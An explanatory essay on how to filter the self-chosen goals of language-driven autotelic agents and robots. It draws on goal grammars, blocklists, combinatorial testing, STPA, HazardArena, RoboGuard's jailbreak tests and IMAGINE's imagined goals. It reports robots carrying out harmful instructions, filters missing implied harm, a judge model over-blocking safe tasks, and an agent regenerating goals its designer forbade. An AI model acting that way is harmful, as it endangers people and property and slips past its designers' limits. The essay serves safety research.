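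For example, we can add to Playground's grammar the recursive rule that "and" can join any two goals, and then apply the two-state machine. The machine must start and finish an allowed sentence in *clean*, and it never returns from *caught*, so every part of the sentence must keep it in *clean*. The slot for an animal can still hold "dog" or "cat" but not "human". After the clean-up, the new grammar is the old one with "human" removed from the list of animals. It still generates infinitely many goals, none of which contains "human".

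A designer could have made that change by hand. The construction becomes more useful when a word is forbidden only in some places. If the pattern forbids "human" after "grasp" but not after "grow", the machine has to keep track of which verb it has just read. The construction then produces two lists of animals, one for "grasp" that leaves out "human" and one for "grow" that includes it.

For a machine with |Q| states, the resulting grammar can have up to |Q|ⁿ⁺¹ times as many rules as the original, where n is the length of the longest rule. Playground's longest rule has four parts ("grasp any red thing"), so a four-state machine could turn each rule into as many as 4⁵ = 1,024. Most of these are useless and can be removed. *The intersection of Finite State Automata and Definite Clause Grammars* gives an example in which a four-word sentence leads to 88 rules, and notes that ordinary parsers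 can be adapted to produce a much smaller grammar. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) offers a far more efficient construction when only finitely many sentences remain, as with goals of limited length.

The new grammar also makes it easy to count the goals left after filtering. Pasti and colleagues prove that each way of building a sentence in it matches exactly one way of building that sentence in the old grammar, paired with one path through the machine. If the old grammar never builds a sentence in two ways and the machine has only one path for each sentence, the new grammar never builds a sentence in two ways either. The multiplying and adding that gave 255 for Playground will then give the number of remaining goals. The new grammar can also restrict the sentences that a language model writes.

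A program can also check in advance whether a grammar generates any sentences, and therefore whether a filter has left the agent without goals. It can combine the goal grammar with a machine that accepts only sentences containing a banned pattern, then check whether the combination generates any sentences. If it generates none, no goal contains a banned pattern, however long the goals are.

No program can tell, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they have a sentence in common. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable, and this one would arise if the designer described the forbidden goals with a second recursive grammar instead of a finite automaton. The proof relies on a puzzle about dominoes, each with one string of letters on top and another underneath. The player has unlimited copies of each domino and must lay some of them in a row so that the top and bottom lines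 read the same. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no program can tell, for every set of dominoes, whether this is possible. If the dominoes are numbered, one grammar can generate the top line of any row, followed by the numbers of its dominoes in reverse order, and another can do the same for the bottom line. The two grammars share a sentence exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could compare any two grammars could also tell whether any such puzzle has a solution, which Post proved impossible.

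It is also undecidable whether two context-free grammars generate the same sentences. A designer therefore can't write a program that checks, for all recursive grammars, whether the grammar in the documentation matches the grammar in the code.

Blocking is still possible despite both results, because a program can test any single sentence against a grammar of forbidden goals when the agent proposes it, even if nobody can say beforehand whether a forbidden sentence will ever come up. With a finite set of goals, like Playground's or BabyAI's, a program can in principle answer both questions by comparing the sentences one by one.

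All of these guarantees concern strings of words. The machine removes every goal containing the word "human" from an infinite set, but it still allows "grasp any animal", which includes grasping humans.

### Forbidding some goals or permitting some

If someone has read every goal in a finite set, it makes no difference whether the designer writes a blocklist or an allowlist. Forbidding 30 of Playground's sentences produces the same agent as permitting only the other 225. The choice matters when a goal turns up that nobody considered.

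If a programmer later adds "child" to the list of animals, this creates eight new sentences, four about grasping a child and four about growing one. The old blocklist lets all eight through, and the old allowlist blocks them.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the allowlist for this sort of reason. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Every list will contain mistakes. A mistake in a list of permissions usually makes the system refuse something harmless, which is safe and which people soon notice. If the mistake is in a list of exclusions, the system usually allows something it shouldn't, and this can go unnoticed in normal use. The ban on the word "human" is a mistake of this second kind, since nothing goes visibly wrong until the agent tries to grasp an animal and picks the wrong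 one.

Forgetting to permit a goal is still a safe mistake when agents choose their own goals, but people are less likely to notice it. An office worker who can't open a file will complain. If the designer forgets to permit IMAGINE to grasp a blue sofa, the agent never tries, and the omission may last as long as the agent does because nobody is waiting for that goal to be achieved.

An allowlist of sentences doesn't protect against changes in what the sentences mean, either. Suppose the designer has permitted "grasp any animal other than human". If "child" is later added to the list of animals, the same sentence also permits grasping a child. An allowlist of outcomes would protect better, because grasping a child is not among the outcomes the designer approved.

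The best-known attack on blocklists is more about numbers. In his polemic *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the firewall pioneer Marcus Ranum calls the habit of listing everything bad "Enumerating Badness". He compares the 75,000 or more viruses that a typical antivirus program knew about with the 30 or so legitimate programs on his own computer, and thinks it absurd to track the longer list. By his account, hundreds of new threats also appeared every month, so the longer list was never complete.

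In Playground, the forbidden list is shorter than the permitted one, with 30 goals against 225. No attacker is inventing new sentences to get around the filter, although an agent that makes up its own goals may do so unintentionally. Ranum's arithmetic therefore doesn't settle which list to use for goal grammars. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument is stronger here because it depends on what happens when a list is wrong, regardless of which list is longer.

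Ranum expected the objection that a large organisation can't know every program it relies on, and replied that a chief technology officer who doesn't know what the technology is doing is not doing the job. That may be fair to managers, but it doesn't apply to the designers of autotelic agents, who want the agent to find goals that nobody thought of. An allowlist of sentences rules out such goals by definition. It also has a practical drawback, since the IMAGINE agents that could invent goals did markedly better on unfamiliar goals than agents that couldn't.

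A post on the programming blog Coding Horror about Ranum's essay calls blocklists fatally flawed as a main defence but acceptable "in helper roles for spot fixes". A blocklist can play that role in a goal grammar, because the grammar is itself an allowlist. The grammar excludes every word outside its vocabulary and every sentence its rules don't generate, so the blocklist only has to remove the forbidden sentences that the rules do generate. Ranum describes a similar system he set up for a bank's website, which accepted only addresses that matched a complete list of correctly formed ones and diverted all other traffic to a locked-down server.

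Refusing by default also assumes that refusal is harmless. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that this made sense in 1975 because computers then mainly stored information, and a person denied access to a file is no worse off than before. Refusal is less clearly harmless when computers control physical things. He cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which, as he tells it, the anti-stall software refused to let the pilots take back control, a refusal that was safe by the software's own criteria.

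An agent at play loses little when a goal is refused, because it can choose another. Refusing a goal could do more harm when the agent is a household robot that may pursue only approved goals. If the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil and "put the pan on the floor" is not on its list, refusing that goal may be the most dangerous thing it can do. The prohibition on grasping humans has the same weakness, because it would also stop the robot from setting out to catch someone who is falling.

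Ranum's essay also suggests a third option besides permitting or refusing a goal. To find suspicious entries in a firewall's logs, he first tried listing the suspicious kinds. He then switched to discarding the entries he knew to be boring and reading the rest, which turned up problems he would never have thought to look for. A designer could likewise let the agent pursue goals on the allowlist, refuse those on the blocklist and hold the rest until a person has read them. This is practical only while the agent produces new goals more slowly than people can read them.

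## Harmless words that combine into a harmful goal

Some forbidden goals contain no suspicious words. The virtual-world designer Randy Farmer describes an early case in *The Untold History of Toontown’s SpeedChat* (2007), a post on the blog Habitat Chronicles. In about 1996, Disney asked his company how to build an online world in which no child could harass another. Someone from Disney suggested letting children build sentences from a limited vocabulary of safe words. Disney's project manager replied that an earlier children's product, KA-Worlds, had tried this. Its makers had spent weeks building menus of basic grammar and harmless nouns, such as cars and animals. The first 14-year-old boy to use the menus composed an obscene sentence about a giraffe and a bunny within minutes, and KA-Worlds dropped the idea.

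Disney later allowlisted whole sentences instead of words. In Toontown, an online game whose chat system dates from 2002, players chose a subject from a menu and then a ready-written sentence about it, so they had no words to recombine.

The KA-Worlds story is a single anecdote, which Farmer wrote down about ten years after hearing it from someone else. The boy was also presumably trying to be rude, whereas an agent that draws its goals from a grammar isn't trying to get around anything. But if it tries many combinations of words, it will still come across the bad ones.

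### Three bad goals out of sixteen

A small made-up grammar shows why banning words works badly here. Its one pattern, "put [water jug, book, towel, pan] on [lamp, shelf, stove, sink]", gives 4 × 4 = 16 goals. Suppose the designer worries only about fire and electric shock. The stove is hot, the lamp is plugged in but has a cool bulb, and the jug is made of metal.

| | lamp | shelf | stove | sink |
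|---|---|---|---|---|
| **water jug** | harmful | safe | safe | safe |
| **book** | safe | safe | harmful | safe |
| **towel** | safe | safe | harmful | safe |
| **pan** | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Three of the 16 goals are harmful, so an agent that picked uniformly at random would choose a harmful one nearly one time in five. But every word in the grammar also appears in at least one safe goal.

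A word filter can only remove whole rows and columns of this table. A filter that permits "put pan on stove" and "put towel on shelf" bans neither "towel" nor "stove", so it also permits "put towel on stove". No choice of banned words can remove the three harmful goals and keep all the others.

Banning "water jug" and "stove" removes the fewest goals of any ban on individual words that stops all three harmful goals. It still removes seven goals, four of them safe, and the robot can no longer move the jug or put a pan on the stove. A filter that bans pairs of words needs three entries (water jug with lamp, book with stove, towel with stove) and removes only the three harmful goals.

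The gap widens as the vocabulary grows. Suppose there are 50 objects and 50 places, and each object is dangerous in just one place, a different one for each object. Only 50 of the 2,500 object–place pairs are harmful, but to block each one, a word filter has to ban either its object or its place. If the filter bans k objects, it must also ban the 50 − k places where the remaining objects are dangerous. That leaves k × (50 − k) permitted pairs, which is at most 625, when k is 25. Even the best word filter blocks 1,875 pairs, of which only 50 are harmful.

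As with "grasp any animal", a list of banned pairs must also cover category words, such as "cloth" if the grammar has one.

### How many words it takes

The interaction order of a harmful goal is the smallest number of words or clauses that must occur together to make it harmful. If a designer objects to every goal that mentions a human, each of those goals has order one. "Put book on stove" has order two, because neither "book" nor "stove" is a problem alone.

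Some goals have order three. A kitchen robot may pour water on a plant, pour oil into a deep fryer, or put a jug of water beside the fryer. Each pair of the words "pour", "water" and "fryer" is acceptable in some goal, but pouring water into a fryer full of hot oil can start a fire.

The order determines how much a person has to read. Another illustrative grammar has 10 verbs, 50 objects and 50 places, and every goal has one of each.

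| What the reviewer checks | Calculation | Number | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 10 + 50 + 50 | 110 | 18 minutes |
| Pairs of words | 10 × 50 + 10 × 50 + 50 × 50 | 3,500 | 10 hours |
| Triples (whole goals) | 10 × 50 × 50 | 25,000 | 69 hours |
| Two goals in sequence | 25,000² | 625 million | 198 years |

If all the harm had order two, the reviewer could stop after checking the pairs. Reading whole goals would be slightly quicker, because each goal contains three pairs. A designer can combine every object with every place and rotate through the verbs, which gives 2,500 goals that together include all 3,500 pairs. The reviewer would then see every harmful pair in at least one goal. But those goals include only a tenth of the triples, so the reviewer would miss most harm of order three.

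A person can read all 25,000 goals in less than two working weeks, which covers every order up to three. Reading every goal becomes impractical when a goal can have two steps. In BabyAI, for example, a person could read every clause but not every pair of clauses.

### What software failures suggest

Software testers have a similar problem, and they have measured how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. This gives 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to test. But if no failure needed more than two particular values at once, testing every pair of values would in effect be exhaustive.

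*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a real medical device failure that occurred only when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the total flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing each setting separately could easily have missed this failure.

Testers can cover all pairs of input values with relatively few tests because each test sets every input at once. With 20 inputs, one test covers 190 pairs. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) say in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that 180 well-chosen tests cover all 19,000. A short goal sentence covers only three pairs, so this method saves a reviewer of goals much less work.

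Several studies have looked at how many failures such tests would find.

| Software | Evidence | Share triggered by one or two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 97% |
| NASA scientific database | 329 error reports | 93% |
| Web browser and server | reports in bug databases | more than 70% |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance module | 41 versions with planted faults | 53% |

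The figure for the aircraft module is the share of faults that tests of all pairs detected. Tests of all combinations of up to five values detected every fault. The most complex medical failure needed four conditions, and none of the browser and server failures needed more than six. NIST's *Our Research Program*, a page from the US standards institute where Kuhn works, gives the same limit of six for thousands of failure reports. NIST calls this general pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of four to six values, but warns that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

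The medical study began with 342 recalls, but only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker write that the results "are not conclusive".

No one seems to have tested whether the interaction rule holds for harmful goals by counting the conditions behind a large set of them. If it does hold, a designer could check only the small combinations. Many household accidents do need only a few ingredients, such as something that burns and something hot, but there are reasons to doubt that the software figures carry over to harmful goals.

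Software failures may need few conditions partly because programmers rarely nest many checks inside one another. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in a longer guide also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, illustrate a two-condition failure with a program that checks whether the pressure is low and, if so, whether the volume is high. The faulty code runs only when both are true. A kitchen has no such structure to limit how many circumstances can contribute to an accident.

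Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say that testing small combinations is effectively exhaustive only if the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex event sequences. A designer doesn't need the interaction rule for single goals of three words, because a person can read the whole list. The rule is needed most for goals with several steps, where the list is too long to read, but that is also where the software evidence is weakest.

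Testers also need to know the right result, because many wrong answers aren't as obvious as a crash. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker call this the oracle problem. When a person reviews goals, their judgement is the oracle. Even a list that includes every harmful combination won't help if the reviewer reads "pour water into the fryer" and doesn't see the danger.

The figures are still a reason to check combinations of more than two words. If a grammar is small enough to read in full, the designer can check every complete goal instead of guessing how many words must combine to make a goal harmful.

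### When the danger is outside the sentence

The 16-goal example assumed that the stove was hot. Putting a book on a cold stove is harmless. The goal sentence is the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the sentence has to either allow a dangerous goal or block a safe one.

The harm needs three conditions (a book, a stove and heat), but only two appear in the sentence, so a reviewer who reads every word of every goal will still not see the third.

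Toontown's players used the same kind of gap deliberately. Disney let players chat freely with one another once they had exchanged a secret code, which they were meant to do in person. The approved sentences gave no way to pass on a code. But after the game added houses with movable furniture, Habitat Chronicles reports, one player would invite another in and arrange the furniture into the shape of each letter or number, and the other would say "Okay" after writing it down.

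An agent that sets its own goals can also create a dangerous situation unintentionally. It might put a book on a cold stove in the morning and choose the goal "turn on stove" in the afternoon. Both goals pass the filter, and neither sentence contains the harmful combination, so even a complete review of two-step goals would miss it. This can't happen in the same way in Playground, because the social partner arranges the scene before each attempt. In a house, the effects of one goal remain when the agent starts the next.

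### Matched tasks for robots

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that robots carry out harmful combinations. It tested vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. These robots followed instructions rather than choosing their own goals, but the experiments show what happens when a machine that has learned a movement receives a harmful goal that needs the same movement.

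A robot that doesn't carry out a harmful instruction may simply be too clumsy, with no sense of the danger. To tell the difference, Chen and colleagues matched each unsafe task with a safe one that has the same setting, starting arrangement and type of movement but a different object or target. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank (a portable battery) on a tray in the safe version and on a stovetop in the unsafe one. If a robot can do the safe version but doesn't do the unsafe one, clumsiness is a poor explanation.

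HazardArena contains 51 risky scenarios in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity. For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues used ten matched pairs of safe and unsafe tasks that covered all seven categories. They trained four models on 1,000 demonstrations of only the safe tasks, then tested each model early in training and at the end.

As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the unsafe ones, even though their training included no demonstrations of unsafe tasks. At the end of training, π0 completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks on average and 33 per cent of the unsafe ones. For VLA-Adapter, a smaller model, the figures were 25 and 22 per cent.

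Those figures understate how often the robots came close to causing harm. Chen and colleagues also recorded whether a robot approached the relevant object and whether it reached a point where the harm was about to happen. π0 reached that point in 61 per cent of unsafe trials, nearly twice as often as it finished. When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, the model NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34 against 36 per cent) but reached the point just before harm much more often (62 against 46 per cent). Judging safety by completed tasks alone would therefore wrongly rank NORA as the safer of the two.

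The pattern was similar on a physical robot arm. Chen and colleagues gave π0 five kinds of task, with 100 trials for each model and instruction. They replaced anything dangerous with harmless substitutes and used a soft mannequin as the baby. After training on safe tasks only, the robot completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the unsafe ones. The gap was small even for handing something over, the task it did best, where it succeeded 89 per cent of the time with the safe instruction and 82 per cent with the one that endangered the baby.

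Like IMAGINE, which achieved goals that its partner never described, the robots applied familiar skills to tasks that were missing from their training.

However, HazardArena mostly tests combinations that are visible in the instruction, such as "Place the phone onto the cooktop." A list of banned pairs could catch that one if someone had thought to include phones and cooktops. The benchmark provides much less evidence about hidden hazards, such as a hot stove that looks the same as a cold one.

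#### A judge, and training to refuse

Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was a second model that judged the scene and the instruction and could stop the robot before it did harm. Their main judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, caught all the electrical, fire and privacy hazards but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away someone's valuables. It also wrongly stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

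Given only the instruction, the same judge caught 92 per cent of the unsafe cases and raised false alarms on 25 per cent of the safe ones. When it also saw a picture of the scene, it caught 83 per cent and raised false alarms on 14 per cent. So most of the evidence of danger in these tasks was in the words, and the picture mainly helped the judge avoid flagging harmless tasks.

The other remedy was training. For each unsafe instruction in the training set, a program generated a demonstration in which the robot approached the scene and then returned to a safe position. Chen and colleagues mixed these with an equal number of demonstrations of safe tasks. π0's success on unsafe tasks fell from 33 to 4 per cent in simulation and from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent on the physical arm. Success on safe tasks hardly changed.

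That is a large improvement, but it depends on someone already knowing which instructions are unsafe. The refusal examples had the same scenario structure as the tests, so the figures don't show how a robot would treat a harmful combination that nobody had included. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were on pairs that looked and sounded alike, such as handing something to a baby. On the physical arm, refusal training cut that failure from 82 per cent to zero, so the weakness may depend on the exact set-up.

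### Harm that people infer and filters miss

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, studied harm that comes from the circumstances around an ordinary task. They kept five simulated kitchen tasks fixed and changed only the stated reason for doing them. Some reasons were innocent, while in others the harm was implied, stated as a fact or announced outright. The robots again followed instructions and did not set their own goals.

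Three commercial or research text filters flagged 92 to 98 per cent of the requests in which the harm was explicit, but between 0 and 6 per cent of those in which it was only implied. Human annotators recognised harmful intent in 82 per cent of the implied cases and wrongly saw it in 10 per cent of the innocent ones, so most of the missed requests were not truly ambiguous.

One of the two robot models, π0.5, completed the task in more than 95 per cent of runs, whatever reason the request gave. When the reason implied harm, π0.5 completed the task with no warning from the filter in up to 95 per cent of runs. The other model failed every request that included a reason, harmless or not, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence.

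Making the filters more sensitive caught more of the implied-harm runs but also flagged more harmless robot instructions. At settings that flagged 1 to 3 per cent of harmless instructions, between 50 and 90 per cent of the implied-harm runs still got through. Most of the filters let through less than half of these runs only when Karne and Balaji allowed them to flag about 10 per cent of harmless instructions.

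The study is small, with one kitchen and 51 sets of reasons, and malicious users are not the main concern with an agent that invents its own goals. But such an agent gives a filter even less information, because its goal states only the task and not the reason for it. The sentence might contain none of the circumstances from which a person could infer the harm. Karne and Balaji suggest that a filter for robots may need to reason about what an action will do, rather than just interpret the wording better.

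### Checking each goal against each situation

Safety engineers have long dealt with commands that are safe at some times and dangerous at others. One of their methods is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Thomas (2020) describes in four steps.

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what.
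3. Find the unsafe commands.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The third step is the most useful for a designer with a blocklist, because it doesn't treat a command as safe or unsafe by itself. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a Japanese guide to this step, uses an aircraft's automatic brakes as an example. A description of an unsafe command has five parts: the controller that gives it, whether the controller gives or withholds it, the command itself, the situation and the resulting hazard. Braking during a normal take-off is unsafe because the aircraft may slow down after it is too late to stop, but the same command is sensible after landing.

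Applying the method to the 16-goal kitchen means treating each goal as a command. Suppose the only facts that matter are whether the stove is hot and whether the lamp is plugged in. These give four situations, and pairing each situation with each of the 16 goals gives 64 cases. Putting the book or the towel on the stove is harmful in the two situations where the stove is hot, and putting the jug on the lamp is harmful in the two where the lamp is plugged in, so six of the 64 cases are harmful.

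A blocklist of the three sentences blocks them in every situation, for a total of 12 cases, six of them safe. A filter that also checks the stove and the lamp can block just the six harmful cases. This would avoid a lot of over-blocking for a robot that rarely finds the stove hot.

But the number of cases doubles with every yes/no fact. For the grammar with 25,000 goals, ten such facts would give 25.6 million cases, or about eight years of reading at ten seconds each. An analyst can greatly shorten this by ignoring facts that don't affect a given hazard, though this depends on the analyst being right about which facts are irrelevant. For the book on the stove, it matters whether the stove is hot but not whether the lamp is plugged in.

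In STPA, Thomas's list of unsafe commands also includes failing to give a needed command, giving one too early, too late or out of order, and stopping one too soon. A blocklist has no entry for missing commands or for commands in the wrong order. Checking the order can catch the case where the robot leaves a book on a cold stove and then turns the stove on. Checking for missing commands covers harmful refusals, as with the pan of hot oil.

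*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using STPA for advanced AI systems, and notes that engineers can start it early in design or apply it to a system already in use. STPA gives analysts a systematic set of questions to ask, but they still have to think of the losses and situations that matter.

### Rules that follow the scene

A robot can identify some dangerous combinations as it operates. The designer writes a few general rules instead of listing every combination beforehand, and a program works out what the rules forbid in the scene in front of the robot.

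In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built RoboGuard, a two-stage system of this kind that protects robots whose plans come from a language model. In their experiments, they gave it three rules: to respect privacy, not to physically harm anyone and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.

In the first stage, a separate language model receives the rules, a description of what the robot can do and an up-to-date map of the places and objects around it. It reasons through how each rule applies to this scene and writes the result in a formal language that can express statements such as "never go to region 2". This model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a user can't use them to stop it from applying the rules.

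In the second stage, a program that uses no language model turns the formal statements into an automaton, the same kind of machine that can check a sentence for banned words. The program then runs the robot's plan through the automaton step by step. If the plan obeys the statements, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program substitutes behaviour that obeys them. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always complies with the formal statements.

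RoboGuard was tested against people deliberately trying to make a robot misbehave. In the main comparison in simulation, it cut the share of attempts that led the robot to carry out an unsafe plan from 92.3 per cent to under 3 per cent, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks. In a smaller test with 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, it cut that share from 100 per cent to zero.

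RoboGuard can also respond to changes that a fixed list would miss. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. No person was on the map at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard wrote a new restriction that kept the robot away from them. In the kitchen example, a rule against putting anything flammable on a hot surface could forbid the book and the towel only while the stove was hot. It could also cover a newspaper that nobody had listed.

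The proof covers only the second stage. RoboGuard's failures occurred because the language model had not written the right restriction, for instance when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, unsafe plans got through 4.3 per cent of the time when the model reasoned step by step and 12.8 per cent when it wrote the restrictions straight away.

Ravichandran and colleagues also acknowledge three broader limits. RoboGuard needs an accurate map, so it can't forbid putting a book on a hot stove if the robot's sensors register the stove as cold. Larger environments and longer sets of rules give the language model more to reason about. And the formal language they used doesn't suit dangers that depend on exactly how the robot moves, such as how fast it can stop.

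Nobody seems to have tried this approach on an agent that chooses its own goals. In principle, the check could run whenever the agent picks a goal and again as the scene changes. But the designer would give up one advantage of a goal grammar, which is being able to read every entry on a blocklist before switching the agent on. A general rule produces its restrictions only once the agent is in the scene.

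## Agents that compose new goal sentences

A blocklist compiled from a goal grammar works only if the agent's goals come from that grammar. IMAGINE's goals do at first, because its partner describes events only in sentences the grammar allows. But the agent later makes up its own sentences from the goals it has collected, without using the designer's rules. An imagined goal is one that the agent composed and was never given.

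Colas and colleagues based the method on construction grammar, a linguistic approach to how children learn to talk. In this account, children first imitate whole patterns, then discover which words can replace one another, and only later combine more abstract patterns. The agent copies the second stage with a procedure called the construction grammar heuristic.

### Swapping words

The heuristic runs after every attempt and uses all the goals the agent knows at that point.

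1. Take the known goals one at a time and compare each with a stock of template sentences, which starts empty.
2. If the goal differs from a template by exactly one word, record the two differing words as interchangeable. If either already belongs to a group of interchangeable words, add the other to that group.
3. If the goal differs from every template by at least two words, store it as a new template.
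4. After the last goal, go through the templates and replace one word at a time with each other member of its group.
5. Discard any sentence the agent already knows. The rest are its imagined goals.

For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in the verb, so the agent treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree".

The heuristic ignores meaning. If two words can replace each other in one sentence, it treats them as interchangeable in every sentence.

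### How a deleted goal comes back

Suppose the designer lets the agent bring people food and water but not pick people up, and so deletes "grasp any human" from its known goals. The heuristic processes the three remaining permitted goals in this order.

| Known goal | What happens |
|---|---|
| "grow any human" | It becomes the first template. |
| "grow any dog" | It is one word away from the template, so "human" and "dog" become interchangeable. |
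| "grasp any dog" | It is two words away from the template, so it becomes a second template. |

The heuristic then replaces "dog" with "human" in the second template, which gives "grasp any human". The last step removes only goals the agent already knows. Because the designer deleted this sentence from the known goals, the heuristic keeps it as a new idea. If the designer had left it there, the heuristic would have discarded it as a duplicate.

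The filter must therefore check the goals the agent imagines as well as those it is given. This takes only a small change to the program, which would keep the blocklist separately and, in its last step, discard every sentence on it along with the known ones.

A quick test could miss the problem, because the result depends on the order in which the agent learns the three goals. Four of the six possible orders bring "grasp any human" back. In the two that begin with "grow any dog", the other goals each differ from that first template by one word, so neither becomes a template and the heuristic finds nothing new. But if the agent later learns "grasp any cat" and "grow any cat", then "grasp any cat" becomes a template, "cat" joins the group that contains "human", and the forbidden goal comes back in those orders too.

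The IMAGINE experiments show the same effect on a larger scale. The partner never mentioned the 64 test sentences, so they were missing from the agent's collected goals as if someone had deleted them. The heuristic composed 56 of them, including all four about grasping a fly and all four about grasping an animal. The eight it did not compose contained "flower", a word the partner never used.

An agent can also get better at a goal that it has restored in this way. The partner described growing animals but never growing plants. When Colas and colleagues first tested the agents on growing plants, the agents brought food and water equally often, although plants need water, not food. Once the agents began to imagine and practise these goals, their learned reward function gave a reward only when they brought water, and they gradually switched to water. The partner also helped them practise by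 adding a human to the scene whenever the agent chose "grasp any human".

People who build such agents see this independence as an advantage. Sigaud and colleagues value IMAGINE's ability to come up with goals its tutor did not mention, which they think gives the agent individuality and makes its learning open-ended.

### The 136 imagined goals

Colas and colleagues ran the heuristic on all the goals the partner could describe and published the resulting 136 new sentences.

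| Kind of sentence | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable test goals | 56 | "grasp any fly", "grow any plant" |
| Ill-formed sentences | 12 | "go bottom top", "grasp red blue thing" |
| Well-formed but unachievable, according to the paper | 68 | "go left top", "grow any lamp" |

The reported precision, the share of imagined goals that are achievable, is 45 per cent. This matches 56 out of 124, which excludes the ill-formed sentences. Including them gives 56 out of 136, or 41 per cent.

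Of the 136 sentences, 80 lie outside Playground's printed grammar, so no blocklist drawn from that grammar contains them. Fifty-six of these are about growing furniture, food or water, 16 combine zone words in ways the rules don't allow, and eight contain two colours.

These sentences make up a large share of the agent's goals. Colas and colleagues say that an agent with imagination draws with equal probability from its known and imagined goals. Once the agent has discovered everything the partner describes, about 29 per cent of the goals it picks lie outside the designer's grammar if half its choices come from each set, or about 24 per cent if it picks evenly from the two sets pooled together.

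A later essay, *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022), calls IMAGINE's goals novel and appropriate, on the grounds that they respect the regularities of language in structure and content. That seems too favorable, since more than half of them break the rules of the language they came from. A sentence that is appropriate in this sense may still be unsafe. For example, "grasp any human" follows every rule in Playground.

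#### "Go left top"

Most people would read "go left top" as "go top left", just as they would understand "go right bottom".

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that researchers should separate the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. One benefit is that researchers can then define precisely when two differently worded goals mean the same thing. A list of forbidden sentences covers only form. If a designer blocked "go top left" to keep an agent away from a stairwell in that corner, the agent could still compose "go left top".

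Whether the agent would then head for the stairs depends on what it has learned. The partner never uses the reversed phrase, so the agent has to work out its meaning from similar sentences and may get it wrong. In a separate test of the reward function, Colas and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.98 on sentences like those used in training and 0.64 on those held back, with large differences between runs. The held-back sentences were all grammatical, so the score may be lower for ungrammatical ones.

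#### "Grow any lamp"

Agents with imagination carried water and food to furniture and to other supplies more often than agents without it. Colas and colleagues compare this behavior to a child trying to feed a doll and count it as useful exploration.

A household robot with the same habit would endanger the lamp, and might also leave food on the sofa and soak the carpet. IMAGINE ignores its success rate when it picks a goal, so it would keep coming back to the lamp even after failing. Four of the imagined goals are about growing a lamp (one for each colour and one for "any"), and the agent would choose one of them about once every 70 or 80 attempts.

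Colas and colleagues suggest that agents could instead favour goals on which they are making progress. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) also warn that language lets people define many unfeasible goals, and that an agent must avoid spending too much effort on them. Favouring progress would probably make the robot give up on lamps, but only after it had watered some. It would not stop the robot from picking people up, because the robot could make good progress at that.

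### Listing what the agent could imagine

Colas and colleagues could still list every imaginable goal in a published table, because the vocabulary in these experiments was fixed. A designer with such a table could block the unsafe goals before training started.

However, the published table may be incomplete. It contains "go left top", which differs by two words from every sentence in the printed grammar. A single run of the published procedure changes only one word, so it could not have produced that sentence from the partner's descriptions. The table also has all six sentences of the form "grasp red blue thing" but only two of the six that begin with "grow". The software may have done something missing from the published steps, or the results may depend on the order in which the agent learned its goals.

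A safer list covers every sentence that any number of word swaps could produce. Playground's vocabulary has four groups of interchangeable words: two verbs ("grasp" and "grow"), four colour words (including "any"), 37 nouns and five zone words. "Go" and "thing" have no substitutes. Swaps never change a sentence's length or replace a word with one from another group, so every result fits one of four patterns.

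| Pattern | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| go + zone word | 5 | 5 |
| go + two zone words | 5 × 5 | 25 |
| grasp or grow + colour word + noun | 2 × 4 × 37 | 296 |
| grasp or grow + two colour words + "thing" | 2 × 4 × 4 | 32 |
| Total | | 358 |

These 358 sentences include all 255 from the designer's grammar and all 80 published sentences outside it. The other 23 are odd sentences, such as "go top top", that are not in the published table. A person could read the list in an hour at ten seconds per sentence.

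The longer list also helps in choosing a filter. Suppose the designer wants to rule out both grasping and growing a human. The list of 30 forbidden sentences from the original grammar misses "grasp red blue thing", and a lenient reward function might count that goal as achieved when the hand holds a red human. A filter that bans the words "human", "animal", "living_thing" and "thing" blocks this sentence and 25 others that the list of 30 misses.

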